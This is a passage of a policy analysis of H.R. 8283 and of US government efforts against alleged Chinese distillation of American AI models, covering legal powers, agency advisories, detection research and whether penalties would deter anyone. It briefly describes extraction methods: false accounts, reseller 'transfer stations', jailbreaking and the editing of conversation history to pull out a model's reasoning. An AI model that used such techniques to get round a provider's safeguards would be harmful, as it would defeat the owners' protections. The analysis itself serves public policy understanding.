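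That law applies only if the copier took a trade secret, meaning information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't have it. An answer that any paying customer could get does not obviously qualify. A model's full reasoning is more likely to, because developers often hide it from users. The volume of copying may matter too. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court said using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes came from a database the owner had already compiled, whereas a model produces its answers only when someone asks.

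Prosecutors would face the same question under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. That law punishes anyone who obtains a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", which describes false accounts well, but prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the answers contained a trade secret.

The main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who get into a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, whether or not the information they obtain is secret. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to information on a computer do not break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. The developer in Toronto who trains a model on answers from an account in her own name would therefore probably commit no computer crime, although H.R. 8283 would treat what she did as an attack. A lab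 that keeps opening false accounts after the model's owner has banned it has a weaker defence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

Few such cases would reach trial in any event. The United States has no extradition treaty with China.

### What the bill would add

| Legal power | A Beijing lab that uses false accounts after a ban | A Toronto developer who uses her own account and breaks the terms |
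|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Yes | Possible, but officials would need a national security or foreign policy reason |
| Executive Order 13694 | Plausible | Doubtful |
| 2022 intellectual property act | Only if the lab took a trade secret | Unlikely |
| Economic Espionage Act | Only if prosecutors proved theft of a trade secret | Unlikely |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Plausible | Probably not |
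| H.R. 8283 | Yes | Yes |

Under H.R. 8283, officials would not have to argue about trade secrets, because the bill's definition of an attack applies whether or not the answers were secret. Otherwise, the bill would mostly add obligations. Officials now choose whether to investigate model copying, publish their findings or propose a listing. The bill would set deadlines for an assessment and a report to Congress, and require a public list of attackers and an Entity List vote.

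### The April memorandum

On April 23, the day after the House committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil leading American models. Asia Times quoted him as saying that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Kratsios also complained that copiers could remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

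An Associated Press story carried by PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), made the memo sound tougher than it was. Kratsios promised to tell American companies about the attackers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, and develop best practices with them. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security considers that wording deliberately open-ended. IAPS wanted the administration to add specific ways to hold attackers accountable and a policy on the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips.

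The promise to help companies coordinate goes beyond H.R. 8283, and the administration could keep it without Congress. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, one of whose employees wrote Just Security's analysis, has asked the two agencies for guidance on distillation, ideally in a similar statement. It is unconfirmed whether they have issued any.

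On April 24, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the companies Anthropic had accused in February, and sent Beijing a formal message. Axios expected President Trump to press for economic concessions on a trip to Beijing planned for the following month.

### The accusation against Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. He said Moonshot had an internal platform for copying American models on a large scale, which let it switch quickly between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also said the company had used advanced Nvidia servers, which he linked to Thailand.

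Kratsios offered no evidence with the accusation. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the government knew. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that he also did not show that any of Fable 5's answers had gone into Kimi K3. It adds that AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to use Fable 5.

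The timing is a reason for doubt, but not a strong one. A developer can benefit from another model's answers without starting a model from scratch, by adding them in the last stages of training, which usually take much less time than the first.

Moonshot said that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. That is consistent with either distillation or independent development, because a student model often trails its teacher, and a model that a smaller competitor builds independently often trails the leading models too.

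Moonshot did not answer Johnson's questions before publication. A spokesperson did not respond to Reuters either, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, and it is unconfirmed whether the company has replied since. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American threats of sanctions by publishing a spokesperson's answer to a question about "so-called 'distillation'". Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

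Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made the threats in a post that week, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation crosses "the line into IP theft", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He did not explain where that line is. If officials decided that Moonshot had crossed it by stealing significant trade secrets, the 2022 act would require sanctions unless the president waived them.

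### The September warning

The government made its broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. BIS had put Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025.

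According to the advisory, the companies used false accounts but also reached the models through cloud providers and through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which saved money.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba separately. According to Johnson, Anthropic said a six-week campaign had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions with Claude. That is more than the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February combined.

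The agencies made a stronger claim than most of the witnesses who advised Congress in April. They called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it, and based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much effort the companies put into copying, but not how much their models gained from it. Toner and Chan, who had looked at similar campaigns, thought other causes mattered as well.

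Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and the 12 include GPT-5, which came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but in that case their dates for the campaign are wrong.

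The list for Moonshot has smaller problems. It counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so copying it would not be an attack under H.R. 8283. These mistakes do not undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but they suggest that officials would need a more careful record before penalising anyone.

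The agencies repeated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, but did not include the records behind the finding. They said Moonshot used distillation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two late stages of training. If that is right, it helps explain how Moonshot could have used a model as new as Fable 5.

The agencies were more cautious than the House Select Committee on China about Beijing's role. They wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", whereas the committee had called it "strategically directed". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* summarised the U.S. government's position: Beijing had tacitly encouraged the copying without directing it.

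The agencies advised American AI companies to:

- watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage
- "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied material is less useful
- compare evidence with other developers, cloud companies and resellers of model access.

Altering answers could harm innocent users, because resellers mix copiers' requests with those of students and programmers, who might then get worse answers without knowing it. Comparing evidence between companies is safer for users but raises antitrust concerns, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could ease.

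The advisory publicly named offenders and described their methods, which is part of what H.R. 8283's assessment would require. But the agencies could choose when to publish it, and it did not require anyone to vote on penalties.

### No known penalty for distillation

As of December 5, there was no sign that the government had responded to distillation by putting any company on the Entity List, freezing its property or prosecuting it. A prosecution is the hardest to rule out because courts can seal indictments.

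An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and others, but Commerce had not published the additions by June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether distillation was among the committee's reasons. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, Miami Herald). Commerce had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

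H.R. 8283 would require a vote on listing offenders, but Commerce could apparently still hold back the next step, as officials did after the committee voted on DeepSeek. The bill's unclassified report to Congress would be harder to put off because it has a deadline.

In July officials also discussed listing Moonshot. An administration official called the talks preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. At the same time, BIS was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had illegally gained access to advanced American chips. Axios reported that the administration had earlier considered listing Chinese AI labs for a different reason, the risks of their open models.

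In late November, Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The seven included a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, as the news site ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The September advisory had accused Alibaba of distillation, but that was not the stated reason for the listing.

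A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 may hurt the accused companies more than a listing for distillation would. It requires licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, whether or not those companies have copied anything. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

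Beijing responded to the new chip rules with restraint. It preserved the trade truce by extending its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). This somewhat weakens the fear of retaliation as a reason not to list a company for distillation. But Beijing was also waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules, and it might react differently to a penalty on one of its best-known AI companies.

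### The administration's view of the bill

The administration has no known public position on H.R. 8283. The White House usually publishes a formal statement on a bill when the House or Senate is about to debate it, and this bill does not seem to have reached that stage. Moolenaar, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that NSTM-4 "complements" his and his colleagues' work in Congress, but he was not speaking for the White House.

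Kratsios's memo and the bill describe much the same problem, and the bill would leave the decision to freeze property with the president. An administration that wanted to choose when to confront Beijing would like the bill's deadlines less, because officials would have to name offenders in a report to Congress by a fixed date, even just before a summit.

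## Is the definition of an attack too broad, and would the penalties deter anyone?

Critics of H.R. 8283 mostly accept that the government should act against companies that use false accounts to copy American models. They object to how much else the bill would cover, and some doubt that its penalties would work. In a critique published in July by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Maldonado calls the bill a strong starting point but asks Congress to narrow it before passing it.

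### When breaking a contract is enough

Maldonado mainly objects that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. She considers these private contracts a poor basis for federal sanctions because they differ between companies, change often and forbid many things that pose little or no security risk. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) makes a similar point about calling distillation theft, arguing that the concept "has no limiting principle" if every breach of terms counts as theft.

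The bill's clause on terms covers only terms that specifically forbid training on a model's outputs, so a customer who merely shares a password against the rules does not commit an attack. But either the model's owner or an "authorized provider", such as a cloud company that hosts the model, can set those terms, and either could later forbid a kind of training it now allows.

Suppose a university team in Zurich opens a chatbot account in its own name, asks 20,000 questions about chemistry and trains a small research model on the answers. Whether this breaks the chatbot's terms depends on their wording. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the terms generally forbid building competing products, and that companies have mostly not enforced the rule. The team's model may not compete with anything, but if the terms forbid any training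 on the chatbot's answers, the team has carried out a "model extraction attack" and become an entity of concern, even though Switzerland is not a country of concern.

The team would probably not face the penalties. Under existing rules, officials need a national security or foreign policy reason to put anyone on the Entity List, and a president would be very unlikely to freeze a university's property over a chemistry model. The public Attackers List has no such requirement. Once officials had identified the team in an assessment, under the bill they "shall" maintain a list that includes it. Officials might never hear of the project, but a cautious university lawyer could still forbid it.

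Suppose a company in Beijing uses thousands of false accounts to ask millions of questions. The false accounts alone make this an attack, so officials would not need the clause on terms. That clause causes most of the trouble for researchers and adds little in the cases that prompted the bill.

Maldonado proposes to define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This definition would cover the Beijing company but not the Zurich team. It would also leave out a large developer that registered its accounts truthfully, through a subsidiary in a permitted country, and then broke the terms on a huge scale.

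CNAS's definition avoids this gap. It includes breaches of contract, but only when the extraction is "at scale" and serves a foreign adversary or someone under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. CNAS says it added the threshold to leave out minor violations.

| Case | H.R. 8283 | Maldonado's proposal | CNAS's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Zurich university team breaks the terms from its own account | Attack | Not an attack: no fraud | Not an attack: small, with no link to an adversary |
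| A Beijing university team trains a small model through one resold account | Attack | Probably not: not systematic | Probably not: small |
| A Beijing company uses thousands of false accounts | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| A Beijing company breaks the terms on a huge scale from accounts in its own name | Attack | Not an attack: no fraud | Attack |

CNAS's version gives the most sensible results in these four cases, although Congress would have to define "at scale", and copiers would try to stay below any fixed number. CNAS still wants Congress to pass H.R. 8283. CNAS describes the bill's entities of concern as linked to a country of concern, which overlooks the Zurich team.

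FDD Action replies that the bill separates authorised distillation from illicit extraction, so it "targets theft without burdening innovation". That is true for people who have the owner's permission, which the Zurich team does not have.

A better reply is that officials are not interested in small research projects. In July, according to Axios, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open AI development, and he criticized only "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". But the bill's definition does not require an attack to be large or covert, and a later administration might be less restrained.

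### Who supplies the evidence

Maldonado expects the Attackers List to depend mostly on what American AI companies tell the government. These companies compete with the firms they accuse, so they would benefit from a rival's listing. The government may have classified intelligence that supports an accusation, but outsiders could not check it. She warns that listings based on hidden evidence could harm wrongly identified organisations and lead to legal challenges abroad.

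The bill makes the evidence harder to see because, when officials publish the list, they cannot disclose an owner's confidential information without the owner's "express permission". This protection encourages companies to share their records, which may reveal how they detect copying. But a company could also supply the main evidence against a competitor and then keep the competitor from reading it.

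Just Security points out that Entity List additions and sanctions are already based on undisclosed records, often including intelligence. The bill would make some of that work public by requiring a report to Congress, a public list and annual updates. The comparison with current practice is fair, but the report would not have to give the evidence for each name.

The government no longer relies only on companies' public accusations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the September advisory the government's most detailed public accounting so far. But the agencies published no underlying records, and their advisory contains errors.

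American courts have sometimes rejected weakly supported listings. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington stopped the Defense Department from treating the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company. The department had based that designation partly on an award to Xiaomi's founder. The designation restricted American investment in Xiaomi, but the Attackers List would have no legal effect of its own, so a company might find a listing harder to challenge.

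Maldonado wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name, even if officials keep their sources and methods secret. The summary could give the dates, the number of accounts, the models copied and the kinds of records officials relied on. It would have to leave out details that would help the next copier avoid detection, and it would not give the accused a chance to answer. If officials had to hear from a company before naming it, they would be more likely to notice if they had confused it with another customer of the same reseller.

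### Can anyone prove that a model was copied?

An investigator has to find out who sent the questions and whether someone trained a model on the answers. Account records can help identify the sender. CNAS divides them into prompt content, customer identity, source network and the customer's behaviour over time. Resellers can disguise the identity and the network, and they mix suspicious requests with ordinary ones. They cannot hide the questions, because the model has to process them. The model's owner may therefore see that somebody is collecting training data without knowing who it is.

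For the second task, researchers study the suspect model's writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) gave leading AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked which developer's model had written each one. The best of them identified 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% of those from the other eight developers. The leading models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers wrote that distillation might be the reason.

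That fits the accusations against both companies, but a resemblance can have other causes. A model can pick up Claude's habits from text on the web, or from another model that learned from Claude. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that the ancestry of modern models is "deeply entangled", and that possible teacher models may have been distilled from one another. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and a lab that trained a model only on Kimi K3's answers might end up with one that sounds like Claude without ever sending Anthropic a question, which would not be an attack under the bill.

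The same paper found it "quite difficult" to establish whether a model was distilled at all. The task is easier if investigators also have an earlier version of the model, because they can check whether the later version has a stronger preference for one teacher's answers.

Investigators often lack the earlier version of a model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the model's current output. The test compares recurring sentence patterns with those of the possible teachers, and can leave the teacher unidentified. It consistently identified the source of publicly released models that had gone through further training after distillation. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) traced two models to GPT, whose answers they had learned from. One was built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama.

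Another approach looks for the copied material itself. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing methods could not tell which examples a model had learned from, and proposed a new one based on how confidently the model predicts its own words. If this worked reliably on large commercial models, Anthropic could check whether a rival had trained on the questions from a suspicious account, which would be much better evidence than a similar style.

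Owners can also prepare evidence in advance by adding a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that someone with the right key can recognise. If a student model picks up the pattern, the owner can look for it in the student's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a related technique as a way to enforce licences. But according to *Watermark Basins* (2026), further training on clean data can weaken the traces in the student's text, although they remain easy to find in its weights. Investigators could download and inspect Kimi K3's weights, but not those of a closed model. The method also works only if the owner added the watermark before the copying.

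Traced accounts and a matching style would together be strong evidence, but either alone could have an innocent explanation. The bill would not require both. It tells officials to examine the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods, but its definition of an attack depends on the purpose of the questions. A company could therefore commit an attack without training a model on the answers, and a clean result on one of these tests would not clear it.

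### Open models, research and American users

Lambert is less worried about this bill than about a general campaign against distillation, which he thinks would harm American researchers and small companies more than Chinese ones. He writes that his institute's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open ones. It can also be hard to say what a model was distilled from. A developer might use GPT to write training examples for a small document-reading model, use that model to prepare a large dataset, and then train a third model from scratch on that dataset. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT, and the bill does not make the answer clear.

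The bill would not cover most of the people Lambert worries about. It would penalise only foreigners and protect only closed models, so Nvidia could keep learning from Chinese open models. The direct risk is to foreign developers of open models who use an American closed model somewhere in their work.

Maldonado fears that political pressure could extend the law beyond its original targets, and wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. Some pressure of that kind already exists. Johnson reported that Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, announced an investigation in April into the use of Chinese models, including in products for American developers.

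Under the bill, a foreign safety researcher could ask a chatbot for dangerous answers to test whether it refuses, because this involves no training. But if the researcher trained a filter on those answers to catch similar ones, the filter would be "another AI model". Research on detecting distillation has the same problem because it needs distilled models to test. A foreign team that distilled a model in breach of the owner's terms would meet the bill's definition of an attacker.

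A blanket exception for research would be easy to abuse, because a company could run its copying through a cooperative university. OpenAI has reported suspicious activity from some university laboratories. An exception limited to small projects would be safer.

The main worry for American users of Chinese models is a freeze, since they could still use a company's models if it were placed on the Entity List. CNAS notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host models from some of the companies accused of distillation. If the president froze Moonshot's property, an American cloud company could no longer pay it. A start-up running a free copy of Kimi K3 would need to know whether relying on Moonshot's licence counted as dealing in frozen property.

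Just Security says these costs are serious but do not rule out penalties. Officials could give companies time to end their dealings and issue general licences that allow certain uses to continue. Lambert estimates that it would take more than six months to build models that others would adopt in place of the Chinese open ones, so a short deadline would be disruptive.

### Would the penalties hurt?

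FDD Action argues that the bill's penalties would make attacks "cost more than they yield". The Center for Data Innovation wrote that such penalties might do little to deter efforts that Beijing approves of if companies came to treat the penalties as "the cost of doing business". Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

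Z.AI offers a partial test of deterrence, because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It has continued to release models, most recently GLM-5.4 in November 2026. In September, the US government named it as one of six companies that had copied American models. Some of that copying may have happened before the listing, but a recent delay suggests that Z.AI still relied on distillation long afterwards. An unnamed person told The Business Times that Z.AI missed its November target for a larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Better safeguards would probably not have delayed a developer that no longer used distillation.

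Z.AI's experience suggests that a listing alone does not stop a determined developer, though it is only one company and might have advanced faster without the listing. The same person said the November rule on overseas data centres could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. That rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on the Entity List, so a new listing would take away less than it would have without the rule.

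A listing also might not legally stop the copying. CNAS explains that BIS does not treat cloud computing or answers from an API as subject to export controls, so an American company could answer a listed developer's questions without a licence. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, a student essay supporting the bill, Hansen (2026) assumes instead that American AI companies would have to block a listed company's traffic. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so this gap in export controls matters more for cloud companies and for services that pass requests on to several models. CNAS wants Congress to close it with a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

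A freeze would be more serious, but its effect would vary by company. DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese investment firm and gives its models away, so it probably has little property for American banks to freeze. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and it sells cloud services around the world. Under a freeze, Americans could no longer deal with it, and many foreign banks would probably stay away too, because they need access to dollars. Alibaba therefore has a strong reason to avoid a freeze, but a freeze would also cost American investors money, which makes the threat less convincing.

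A listing alone could lose a company business. A European bank choosing a model might avoid a supplier whose property Washington could freeze next, and an American cloud company might drop the supplier's models rather than check every affiliate. These losses would matter more to companies that want foreign customers and investors than to a laboratory that relies on Chinese money, and they would not stop people from using models they had already downloaded.

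Resellers may be even harder to deter. CNAS would penalise them first but acknowledges that they often reappear under new names. In 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Lambert expects Chinese companies to continue the abuse even if the United States penalises it. Just Security says Chinese labs can also pick up copied abilities from one another's open models, which penalties on particular companies cannot easily prevent.

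A president could bargain with the threat of sanctions, as Just Security hopes, only if the companies believe that sanctions would otherwise follow. Washington has not published DeepSeek's approved listing, which makes the threat harder to believe. In July, Beijing also warned of countermeasures if Washington introduced restrictions, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington* (2026).

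So far, there is better evidence for technical defences than for penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of their conversations with Claude, a technique that had helped copiers extract its reasoning. Better defences also support penalties, because they force copiers into more elaborate deception, which is easier to tell apart from ordinary use. The bill's reporting channel and public guidance might therefore do more against copying than its sanctions.

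### The lawsuits against American developers

Several American AI companies are themselves being sued over training data. Johnson notes that they built their models largely by collecting other people's work from the internet, and that critics say they took it almost entirely without consent or payment. Sokhansanj warns that if these companies may train on everyone's work but can forbid anyone to train on theirs, a few of them will gain even more economic power.

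The comparison is strongest on permission. A novelist whose book helped to train Claude and a company whose chatbot helped to train Kimi K3 can both complain that someone used their material to build a competing product. The novelist may even have the better claim to the text. Sokhansanj points out that an AI system cannot be an author under American copyright law, and that the law protects its output only if a person contributed enough to it.

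American companies also copy one another. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and he answered "Partly". H.R. 8283 would not apply to xAI because it is American. A supporter can justify exempting American companies on national security grounds, but not by saying that distillation is always theft.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to access. American developers collected much of their material from public web pages, while the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to enter services that were closed to them. American developers have not always respected limits on access either. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that Anthropic could train its models on books without permission, but could not build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to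 pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Beijing also accused Washington in July of distilling Chinese models, The News International reported. Lambert's account of Nvidia's Nemotron models suggests that Americans do learn from Chinese models. But Chinese developers chose to release those models, often under licences that allow such use. The bill calls learning from a model with permission legitimate research.

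The judge in *Bartz* treated the training and the piracy as separate acts. Lambert and Sokhansanj want policymakers to make the same distinction for distillation and penalise false accounts and other abuse of access. American developers could support that rule without undermining their own defence in court. They would find it harder to argue that training on someone else's text is wrong whenever the owner has forbidden it, because many of the authors suing them make the same argument.
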